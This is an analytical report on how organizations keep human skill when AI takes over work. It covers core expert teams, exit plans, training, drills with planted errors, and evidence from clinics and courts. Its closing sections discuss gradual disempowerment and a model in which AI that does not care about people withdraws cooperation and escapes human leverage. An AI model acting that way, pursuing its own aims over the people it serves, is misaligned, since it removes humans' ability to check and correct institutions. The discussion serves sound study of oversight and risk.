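Suppose 5 percent of the 800 weekly claims come from people who are dying or about to lose their homes. Deciding those 40 claims takes four experts, each handling ten a week. Auditing a sample of 60 claims a month, or about 14 a week, takes fewer than two. The office therefore starts with four experts, adds two to cover leave and illness, and adds another two because experts who teach decide fewer claims, for a total of eight, or a fifth of the staff. An office whose work can all wait a month would need fewer experts, mainly for audit.

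The choice of tasks matters as much as the number. The team should handle whole claims, from the first request for records to the final letter, instead of working from summaries. It should get a random mix of ordinary claims, so that its members know what a normal claim looks like, plus a share of the hard ones. It should also be the first to decide claims under a new law, since nobody can test the AI on those until a person has worked out the right answers. Its members are also the best people to write the test claims and judge rival suppliers' drafts, so the team is useful for all three tests.

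The team's members should hold regular posts, as Botswana's foreign experts did, and colleagues should rotate through the team. Otherwise it could become as isolated as Cambodia's project offices. The team also needs the authority to stop a batch of drafts. It can lose that authority over time, as Britain's Government Digital Service did when later governments moved it from department to department.

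The best evidence for core teams comes from aircraft engine makers and California's highway engineers, but no study has compared offices that adopted AI and had a core team with those that adopted it and had none.

### Exit plans that someone has tried

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, or DORA (*Regulation (EU) 2022/2554*, 2022), has since January 2025 required banks, insurers and other financial firms to prepare exit plans for outside technology services that support their critical or important functions. An AI model that a bank rents to help decide loans would probably count. The firm must plan for the supplier failing or its service getting worse, and work out how to move the data and the work to another supplier or back in house. It must document the plan, test it sufficiently and review it periodically. The contract must also oblige the supplier to keep the service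 running during a transition period.

A related technical standard, the European Union's *RTS on ICT risk management framework* (2024), requires firms to test whether they could keep their critical functions going through an interruption. DORA therefore covers the operate test as well as the replace test.

These rules are stricter than those most government offices face, but a bank could probably meet them without keeping its loan officers practised at assessing loans. It might name a second AI supplier as its fallback, copy its data across once a year and confirm that the software runs. This would show that the bank can change supplier, but not that anyone there can judge the new model's decisions. The transition period also can't guarantee supply if a government restricts a model. When the US government ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to restrict access to two models, no contract could have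 obliged the company to keep supplying them.

American federal rules focus on contract terms. OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), a memo from the White House budget office, tells agencies to consider data portability and whether systems can work together, to avoid costly dependence on one supplier. According to JD Supra, it recommends that agencies ask bidders about knowledge transfer, data and model portability, licensing and transparent prices. For a benefits office, the portable data should include the examiners' corrections to AI drafts.

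The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys technology for much of the federal government, has since issued a contract clause for AI. The clause took effect on October 19, 2026, with some changes that industry groups had requested (Robles (2026), in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). GSA issued it ahead of formal rulemaking, as a temporary departure from the normal regulations (Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*), so the wording could still change. Some commenters on the draft were relieved but still worried about how the clause would work in practice (Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*).

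The clause combines notice of a model change with access to the new model and a chance for the buyer to run its own tests. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, recommends that private companies ask for the same terms, while recognizing that they lack GSA's bargaining power. With notice alone, an office knows when its model will be withdrawn, but not whether the replacement will deny claims the old one would have granted. A buyer benefits from the right to test only if it has test claims and people who know how those claims should be decided.

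Zava had earlier recommended a "warm fallback", a second option that the buyer keeps ready to use. The claims office could connect a rival's model and send it 16 claims a week, or 2 percent of the total. The office would need a second security review, a small budget for using the model, and a few hours of an expert's time to compare the rival model's drafts with the usual ones. It would learn about broken connections and unsuitable instructions before it had to rely on the fallback.

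It is too early to know how well either set of rules works. GAO, Congress's audit office, found that the agencies it examined were not yet systematically collecting lessons from their AI purchases. Without such records, each agency has to find out for itself which contract terms a supplier will accept and which ones help it leave.

### Training by design

A core team also needs successors. If its eight experts stay for ten years on average, the office loses 0.8 of them a year. If training takes four years and a quarter of trainees leave before finishing, the office has to take on about one trainee a year and will have about four at any time. The economic models of apprenticeship suggest that the office needs to protect these trainee posts in its budget, but no study shows that protected posts have preserved skill in an organization that uses AI.

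In their framework for delegating to AI, Tomašev and colleagues propose that the system that divides work between people and AI agents should also help train people. It would occasionally give people tasks that AI could do more efficiently, just to keep them in practice. For junior staff, it would track each person's progress and choose tasks at the edge of their ability. AI might supply a template at first, then withdraw this help as the person improved.

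A new examiner in such a system would begin with simple claims and a checklist of records to request. After a few months, the system would remove the checklist, then add claims where two doctors disagree, and later claims that depend on where and when a toxic exposure happened. The proposal makes more sense than having trainees watch an AI work, which Tomašev and colleagues dismiss as too passive.

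However, the system would have to estimate how hard a claim is before anyone had decided it, and a claim with missing records can look easy, so an expert might need to correct its choices. The approach also conflicts with the framework's proposal to interrupt human reviewers mainly when a task is critical or uncertain, so that constant requests don't make them careless. That uses experts' attention well, but a trainee who sees only the doubtful cases will never learn what an ordinary one looks like. The office would need different rules for experts and trainees. The framework is a proposal, and nobody has tested this part of it.

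A less time-consuming option is to have people attempt a task before they see the AI's answer. If examiners fully decided one claim in ten before opening the draft, their output would fall by about 9 percent. Asking only for a provisional decision and the main reason would take less time, but would also give less practice in finding evidence. The closest test of this approach is the Turkish school trial, in which the guided tutor avoided most of the harm caused by the chatbot.

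### A drill for the claims office

An office has to measure its capacity to know whether it still has enough, because none of these practices shows that. In a training consultancy's survey of just over twenty airlines, 30 percent admitted having limited knowledge of how well their pilots fly by hand, according to Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025). The sample is small and the consultancy has an interest in the subject, but it asked the people in charge of training, who had little reason to exaggerate their own ignorance.

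The claims office could run a drill every quarter. It picks ten of its forty examiners at random and switches off their AI for a week, without announcing the week in advance. From Monday to Wednesday they decide 36 ordinary new claims, and a member of the core team finds that 30 of the decisions are right. Ten examiners in full practice would decide 60, so these ten are working at half the normal rate. This suggests that the whole office could correctly decide about 200 claims a week without AI, and that its backlog would grow by 600 claims in every week of an outage.

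On Thursday and Friday each examiner gets two hard claims from a collection in which the core team has restored every claim to how it looked on arrival, before anyone had found the missing records. Three of the ten examiners decide both correctly. That would suggest twelve of the forty in the office, but with a sample of ten the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 24. The office therefore tests a different ten each quarter. After a year it has tested all forty and found nine who can decide hard claims alone.

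Meanwhile, the core team plants 20 errors in the drafts that the other examiners review during the quarter. Airport scanners test their operators in a similar way, by inserting images of weapons into pictures of real bags. The examiners catch nine of the 20, or 45 percent. An estimate of the AI's true error rate is then

errors that reviewers report ÷ share of planted errors they catch

If reviewers report errors in 1 percent of drafts, the true rate is probably about 2.2 percent. With only 20 planted errors, the true rate could be anywhere from 1.5 to 4.3 percent, even if the planted errors resemble real ones. One person has to keep a list of the planted errors and, before the letters go out, remove any that the reviewers missed.

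The ten examiners decide 36 real claims in their week without AI instead of 200, so the office loses 164 of the 10,400 decisions it makes in a quarter. Including the time spent checking, the drill reduces the quarter's output by a little under 2 percent.

The drill has to include surprises. The FAA notes that pilots know many of the standard hand-flown exercises well and may do better on them than their skill warrants, so it suggests scenarios such as a visual approach from 20 miles out with no automatic aids or help from controllers. The office also has to make sure that the examiners work alone, which Shen and Tamkin found hard to enforce in their early trials with programmers.

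Punishing individuals for poor drill results would be the most damaging mistake. Airlines record data from every flight, and the consultancy's survey found that some pilots avoid flying by hand because they are afraid the data will make them look bad. Less experienced pilots also practise less, although they need it more. An examiner who does badly in the drill should get more practice, and managers should be judged on whether the office has enough capable people, including the next set of trainees.

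### How good is the evidence?

The table ranks the practices by how much evidence there is that they preserve capacity. The ranking is a judgment, because the studies measure different things.

| Practice | Tests it mainly serves | Best evidence | Tested with AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular unassisted work | Operate, audit | Several studies of pilots link recent practice to skill, but none assigned the practice at random | Not as a way to maintain skill at work |
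| Tools that protect learning | Operate, audit | One large randomized trial, in a school | Yes, with students over a few weeks |
| Core in-house team | All three | Highway engineers and engine makers | No |
| Drills and planted errors | Measure operation and audit | They reveal weaknesses well, but there is little evidence that they fix them | Planted errors yes, office drills no |
| Exit plans and contract terms | Replace, some audit | Sound reasoning and new laws, with few results so far | Rules now apply, but nobody has measured their effect |
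| Protected junior posts and training by task routing | All three, years later | Economic theory and a proposal | No |

A practice that ranks low in the table can still be a good idea. Contract terms are easy to request before signing, so an office should get them even without a trial. A core team reduces output by a tenth every year, so it would be worth testing in a few offices before a whole government adopts it. A department with thirty similar offices could choose ten at random to have core teams, then run the same drill in all thirty for three years. The department would learn more from this trial than from the aviation studies.

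### Why managers cut them

Replacing the 80 decisions a week that the core team costs would take four more examiners with AI. At $100,000 each, that is $400,000 a year. Suppose that a failure serious enough to need the team has a 5 percent chance of happening in any year. If emergencies were its only use, the team would pay for itself only if it prevented at least

$400,000 ÷ 0.05 = $8 million

of harm each time. A long outage or thousands of wrong denials could easily cost that much, though most of the cost would fall on claimants and never appear in the office's budget.

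A manager who stays for three years has only a 14 percent chance of seeing such a failure, so six out of seven who abolish the team will leave with a lower budget and no visible damage. The Navy's decision looked just as sensible for years. In 2004, an officer who later taught at the Naval Academy spent two weeks learning to navigate by the stars, then served on a cruiser and never needed a sextant.

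A written rule gives some protection only if someone checks that people follow it. The Coast Guard requires its largest classes of ships to "maintain proficiency in the art of celestial navigation", but according to an article from the U.S. Naval Institute, most sextants get more attention during annual property inventories than from the officers on watch. DORA is more likely to work, because financial supervisors can ask to see a bank's exit plan and the results of its tests.

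Practices last longer when they also produce something useful in ordinary years. California's engineers save the state money on every road, so their value doesn't depend on a disaster. A core team that only waits for the AI to fail will probably be cut before that happens. If the team finds wrong denials each month, writes the tests for each new model and trains next year's examiners, its manager has results to show when budgets are set.

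## When is losing a human capacity harmless, and how far does the comparison with aid hold?

A manager may be right to abolish the core team. Organizations have always dropped skills that machines took over, and they rarely want them back. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For* (Yao, 2026) mentions grinding grain, navigating by the stars and calculating with logarithm tables as things most people no longer do, and deciding disability claims by hand may become another.

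### Skills that nobody misses

Before electronic calculators, an engineer could multiply two large numbers by looking up their logarithms in a printed table, adding them, and looking up the answer. Offices that bought calculators in the 1970s soon had staff who couldn't do this, but the offices lost nothing of value. Calculators are cheap, many companies make them, and they break one at a time. Anyone who can estimate will notice an answer that is ten times too big. The office can therefore still operate, audit and replace its calculators. The Stimson Center's *Don't Tread on Me* calls the old fear that calculators would ruin people's mathematics unfounded, but argues that AI is different because it also substitutes for judgment.

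Lift attendants are a similar case. They once had to stop the car level with each floor by hand, and hardly any building now employs someone who can. If an automatic lift fails, people take the stairs while a repair firm fixes it.

Keeping an old skill takes money and can endanger people. In 1967 a Delta Air Lines crew crashed a DC-8 near New Orleans while practising for engine failures, killing all six people aboard and 13 on the ground. Practice can also harm the people an organization serves. If AI caused the higher detection rate among the less experienced doctors in the Norwegian colonoscopy trial, those doctors would miss polyps in about three more patients for every 100 examinations they did without AI to stay in practice. Airlines moved their most dangerous exercises into simulators, and hospitals could do some of this practice on recorded videos, but both cost money.

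Deferring to AI is also not always a bad sign. *Who's in Charge* (2026), a study of how people use language models, treats deference as neither disempowering nor a problem in itself. For example, an examiner who accepts a computer's arithmetic has more time for the medical evidence.

The objection is strongest for tasks that taught people nothing else. Yao distinguishes a task that has become unnecessary from the practice through which people developed judgment. Doctors don't need to calculate every risk score by hand, but they have to know enough to notice an implausible one. In the benefits office, formatting decision letters probably teaches examiners very little, but tracking down records teaches them which clinics send incomplete files, which they need to know to audit a draft. The office could safely automate the formatting and have staff continue to track down some of the records.

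Organizations also can't easily predict which skills they will need again, as the Navy found with celestial navigation. But not every organization has to keep every skill. The Navy could recover this one because one other academy had kept teaching it. Thirty benefits offices might similarly share one good training team, which would cost far less than each having its own.

### AI and the aid adviser

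Like an aid adviser, AI can do an official's job well without the official getting any better at it, but AI is much cheaper. The Center for Global Development's *How to Do Technical Assistance (Well)* reports a survey of education officials in 35 aid-receiving countries. On average, they were indifferent between a $33 million project and a $30 million project with a full-time adviser, which implies that they valued the adviser at about $3 million. Few ministries can have an adviser for every official, but they could give every official an AI assistant that is available at midnight and explains things in Khmer as well as English. The knowledge would then no longer depend on a single counterpart who might leave.

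AI also comes with no salary supplements, so it doesn't draw officials away from their regular duties as donor projects did in Cambodia and Uganda. But government pay doesn't rise with AI use, so an official who learns a lot from AI may still leave for a better job.

AI lacks some of what makes a good adviser useful. According to the Center for Global Development, the best advisers work in the same offices as local officials, take direction from senior staff, and check every day that people are doing what they agreed to. They learn who needs which training by being there. An AI assistant has only the files and what people tell it, so its advice may never account for something like half the department leaving at noon for a second job.

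The main problems with aid carry over to AI unevenly:

| Problem with aid | Does it apply to AI? |
|---|---|
| Outsiders did the work instead of teaching it | Yes, and AI can do far more of the work |
| Advisers benefited from staying needed | Partly, because the supplier earns more when customers rely on it |
| Projects drew officials away with higher pay | Mostly no, though AI companies compete for technical staff |
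| Project offices kept know-how outside the ministry | Only where a contractor or donor runs the AI separately |
| Donors counted documents instead of ability | Yes, when managers count only claims closed and days waited |
| Work stopped when the donor left | Yes, if someone else pays for the AI or can withdraw it |

A government that buys its own AI is in a better position than Cambodia was, because it can choose and dismiss its supplier. A poor country that gets AI through a donor could end up depending on both the donor and the supplier.

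Aid advisers were also too few to take over a whole function. They might draft a new benefits law, but they could not decide every claim under it, so local staff still got practice. AI can decide the simple claims as well as the hard ones, which leaves no easy work for beginners. So even if AI is a better teacher, it could be worse than aid for the next generation of staff.

The other difference is that AI can fail in many institutions at once. Suppose thirty offices each depend on their own adviser, and each adviser has a 2 percent chance of leaving suddenly in a given year, so that an average of 0.6 offices lose their adviser each year (30 × 0.02). If the offices instead share one AI model with a 2 percent chance of becoming unavailable, the average is the same, but either every office loses its help or none does. An office that loses its adviser can borrow someone from the other 29, but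 no office has staff to spare when all thirty lose their AI at once.

A shared mistake is also harder to notice. If one office's adviser misunderstands a rule, that office's denial rate may stand out from the others. If a model update introduces the same mistake in all thirty offices, comparing their denial rates won't expose it.

### Capacity where there was little

Little capacity can be lost where a job was barely getting done. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD. In Kenya, clinical officers with a three-year diploma provide much of the primary care, often with no senior colleague to consult.

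Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, gave some of its clinical officers an AI tool that checks their notes during a visit. It shows a green tick if it finds no problem, a yellow bell for moderate concerns, and a red warning that the clinician must read before continuing. The clinician still makes every decision. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits with and without the tool. Independent doctors who reviewed the notes found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it. Some of the researchers work at OpenAI, whose model the tool used.

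The clinicians also seem to have learned from the tool. The share of their visits that triggered a red warning on the first check fell from 45 percent at the start to 35 percent by the end. The first check covers what clinicians write before the AI comments on it, so it measures their own work more directly than the error rates do. But they may partly have learned what to write to avoid warnings. Missing vital signs triggered a red warning, for example, so some of the improvement could be better paperwork. Nobody removed the tool to test what the clinicians could do without it.

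A randomized trial at the same clinics had a less impressive result. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly gave the tool to 52 of 103 clinical officers and followed both groups' patients for 14 days. Experts again preferred the notes written with AI, and the odds that they judged a treatment plan appropriate were 71 percent higher in the AI group. But treatment failed for 2.2 percent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 percent in the control group. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with AI, a difference that could be due to chance. Failures are so rare in primary care that a trial would need about 139,000 people to determine whether the tool reduces them, according to Michigan Public (2026).

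The tool cost about 4 cents per patient, so even a small benefit could be worth the money. Clinicians may have missed some of the benefit. When experts reviewed 1,000 red warnings, they rated about 92 percent of the advice safe and appropriate and 4 percent unsafe to some degree. Clinicians fully followed only about a fifth of it, and the experts thought their decision whether to follow it was justified in just 28 percent of cases. A clinic that adds AI therefore still needs staff who can recognize good advice.

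Penda was already an unusually capable organization before it adopted the AI tool. An earlier set of computerized reminders, together with other improvements, had raised its compliance with national guidelines from 40 percent to more than 90 percent. Its own quality team examined 100 random cases from the first version of the tool, and its staff helped design the second. They built it so that they could swap in another company's model. Penda therefore had some ability to audit and replace its AI, which a struggling public clinic might not have.

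Courts can be just as short of staff. Pakistan has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges to three groups. The first got an AI assistant built on Pakistani law, plus training in how to use it. The second got the assistant and a general course on technology, and the third got only the course. A district with a typical share of judges in the first group resolved 6.3 percent more cases a year, or about 1,850, and slightly fewer of its decisions went to appeal. The Center for Global Development hopes for an improvement of roughly this size from good technical assistance.

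Training quadrupled judges' use of the assistant and moved them towards editing and summarizing, where mistakes are easy to see, and away from broad legal questions. In about a fifth of all requests, judges still asked the AI to evaluate a decision or draft reasoning by itself, according to The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs*. Appeals are also an imperfect measure of quality, because many people who lose unfairly can't afford one. Like the Kenyan studies, the experiment didn't test what judges could do after losing the assistant.

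An agency's few experts can sometimes outperform software. In Senegal, tax inspectors chose half of the year's audits and a risk-scoring formula chose the other half. *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025) found that the formula's audits detected 89 percent less evasion, or 47 percent less in another version of the analysis. Inspectors were also less likely to carry out the formula's audits than their own. The formula was far simpler than a modern language model, but Bachas and colleagues calculate that even machine learning would have helped only moderately, because the tax data were poor and the inspectors knew things that weren't in them. An agency that let those inspectors go would lose knowledge that no model could get from its files.

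Poor data can also be a reason to use AI. The International Growth Centre, a research organization, argues that adding AI to an agency's existing work is faster than rebuilding its data systems, and has tested a language model on Zambia's labour statistics. Zambia's statistics office could use AI this way without dismissing anyone if it has more work than its staff can do.

Donor money probably reduced the pressure on Cambodia's government to pay its own officials properly, and cheap AI could similarly let a health ministry put off training doctors. But patients who need a diagnosis now can't wait for new doctors to be trained. AI adds capacity most clearly when a government uses it to improve care now and keeps training people as fast as it would have without it.

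### Do institutions serve people because they need them?

Even if every office manages its AI sensibly, the public might lose control over what those offices do. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that this could happen slowly, without any AI system seizing power. Their argument can be condensed into four steps:

1. Institutions serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials.
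2. AI will reduce that need.
3. As it does, people will lose influence over the institutions, even if they can still vote.
4. Losses in the economy, politics and culture will make each other worse, until people can't reverse them.

Suppose a minister orders the benefits office to deny claims that qualify under the law. If examiners write the decisions, forty of them can stop the work by refusing. If AI writes the decisions and people only approve them in batches, the minister needs just one person who will cooperate. The office has then lost a check on unlawful orders, although nobody designed that check and it doesn't appear in any budget.

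**The first step** has some historical support. *Democracy Isn't Ready for the AI Revolution* suggests that ordinary citizens gained power when factories brought workers together where they could strike, and when states came to depend on their taxes and their willingness to fight. But it acknowledges that there is no single accepted theory of what caused democracy. Being needed is clearly not enough by itself, since slave owners needed enslaved people's work and still treated them terribly. It may not be essential either. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) notes that states that get little of their money from taxes tend to be less accountable to their citizens. Yet Botswana grew rich on diamonds and kept holding free elections.

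**The second step** is a prediction. Most firms still use AI for only a few functions, and institutions may continue to need people if new kinds of work keep appearing for them to do. Mohseni accepts this possibility but points to American horses and mules, most of which disappeared after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. People have advantages that horses lacked, including votes and property.

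One objection to **the third step** is based on property. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that if AI systems earn no wages, the income from their work will go to their owners, and that governments could heavily tax any wages AI did earn. Economic power might become very concentrated, but people as a whole would keep it. This is a good reply to the claim that everyone would lose power, but it is less comforting to someone who owns no shares. Property and taxes also depend on a government that enforces the rules fairly, and whether it would do so is the point in doubt.

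Critics of **the fourth step** expect people to fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, objects that scenarios of gradual decline include only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out protest, political conflict and collective action. The Australian bank union that reversed job cuts and the subpostmasters who sued the Post Office both fit this criticism. Disempowerment is also permanent only if there is no realistic way to restore the lost influence, according to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026), and an office with nine good examiners is far from that point.

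But resistance also requires some capacity. The subpostmasters won only after their lawyers obtained Fujitsu's records and found experts who could read them. Sahoo argues that appeals and public registers won't protect people once nobody has the expertise to use them. This point holds without his dates for when it might happen, which have little support.

### Law, competition and other AI systems

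The public can keep control of institutions that don't need its work. Children and retired people have rights even though employers don't need their work, because laws protect them and other people enforce those laws. The Stimson Center proposes that US law require a named official to review life-altering AI decisions and record the reasons for approving or rejecting them. Agencies would also have to publish how their AI makes decisions and how people can appeal.

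Companies compete for customers, and governments can choose between suppliers. AI can also help people challenge institutions. German social courts, for example, have seen a surge of AI-written claims. A claimant who could not afford a lawyer can now get a well-argued appeal for almost nothing.

Mohseni tests how far such protections could go if AI became much more capable than people. In the model, people and AI divide a fixed stock of resources. AI working alone can produce only a fraction θ of what it produces with human help, so it will give up at most a share 1 − θ of the resources for that help. If AI can do 70 percent as well alone, people can get up to 30 percent. If it can do 95 percent as well, they can get at most 5 percent. Competition between AI systems can raise people's share to that limit but not beyond it, because competition does not make human help more necessary.

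A small share might be enough, because AI also makes resources more productive. If people can do *s* times as much with the same resources as before, they need only 1/*s* of them to be as well off as they were. In the simplest version of the model, trade alone can protect people as long as

1/s < 1 − θ

If AI makes resources ten times as productive, people need a tenth of them for the same output. They can get that tenth through trade only while AI working alone does less than 90 percent as well as it does with people.

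Laws and other institutions can help by making it costly for AI to stop cooperating. Let γ (gamma) be that cost, as a share of what AI could produce. The condition becomes

1/s < 1 − θ + γ

If AI no longer needs people at all, θ is 1 and the cost γ has to be more than 0.1 in the same example. Someone has to be able to impose that cost. If courts and police run on AI, whether they impose it depends on what that AI does, and Mohseni concludes that "binding institutions move the alignment question to the enforcer". If AI remains a tool, the same question applies to whoever controls it, such as a minister or a company.

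These limits apply to an AI that doesn't care about people at all. The model lets the degree of care vary, and an AI that fully shared people's aims would have no conflict with them. Mohseni also assumes that AI needs people less as it becomes more capable. The danger is much smaller if AI cares about people or keeps needing them. The model is more useful for identifying what to measure than for predicting what will happen. Mohseni recommends tracking both how capable AI is and how much it still depends on people.

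For today's institutions, the argument suggests protecting some capacities more than others. A society could still control its offices if most of them lost the ability to decide claims by hand, provided that its judges, inspectors and appeal tribunals could recognize and stop wrong decisions. Other AI systems can help them search for mistakes, but someone has to choose those systems and decide what to do when they disagree. Yao adds that a few experts are not enough if claimants have no practical way to reach them. A core team might therefore answer claimants' questions as well as audit drafts.

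### When the loss is dangerous

An organization can usually lose a skill safely if the function is minor, failures happen one at a time, anyone can see whether the work is right, or people can quickly learn to do it again. The danger is greatest when none of these is true, as these rough judgments show:

| Lost ability | Critical function? | Shared failures? | Hard to verify? | Slow to recover? |
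|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running a lift by hand | Rarely | No | No | No |
| Multiplying with logarithm tables | Yes | No | No | No |
| Calculating pay without software | Yes | Sometimes | No | Usually not |
| Navigating without satellites | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | Yes |
| Deciding hard disability claims | Yes | Yes, if offices share a model | Yes | Yes |

The conditions make each other worse. When a model is wrong, the number of people it harms is roughly

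wrong decisions a week × offices using it × (weeks to notice + weeks to fix)

Suppose a new version of the model wrongly denies 40 claims a week in the invented benefits office. If staff notice within six weeks and need another four to switch models, the office wrongly denies 400 claims. If nobody can judge the model's drafts, the office might learn of the problem only from appeals after 78 weeks, then keep using the faulty model for another year while it finds and trains people who can fix the problem. By then it would have wrongly denied 5,200 claims. If thirty offices used the same model, the totals would be 12,000 and 156,000.

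Each condition also suggests a different remedy. Where the work allows them, mechanical checks can help an agency notice faults sooner. Using several models can limit how many offices a fault affects. An agency that can't do either needs people who can recognize and correct mistakes, and it has to train them in advance because recovery can take years.

The danger of losing a skill also depends on what other organizations do. If one of thirty benefits offices stops training examiners, it can hire them from the others, but not if they all stop. This wouldn't be visible in any single office's figures, so someone has to track training across all thirty.
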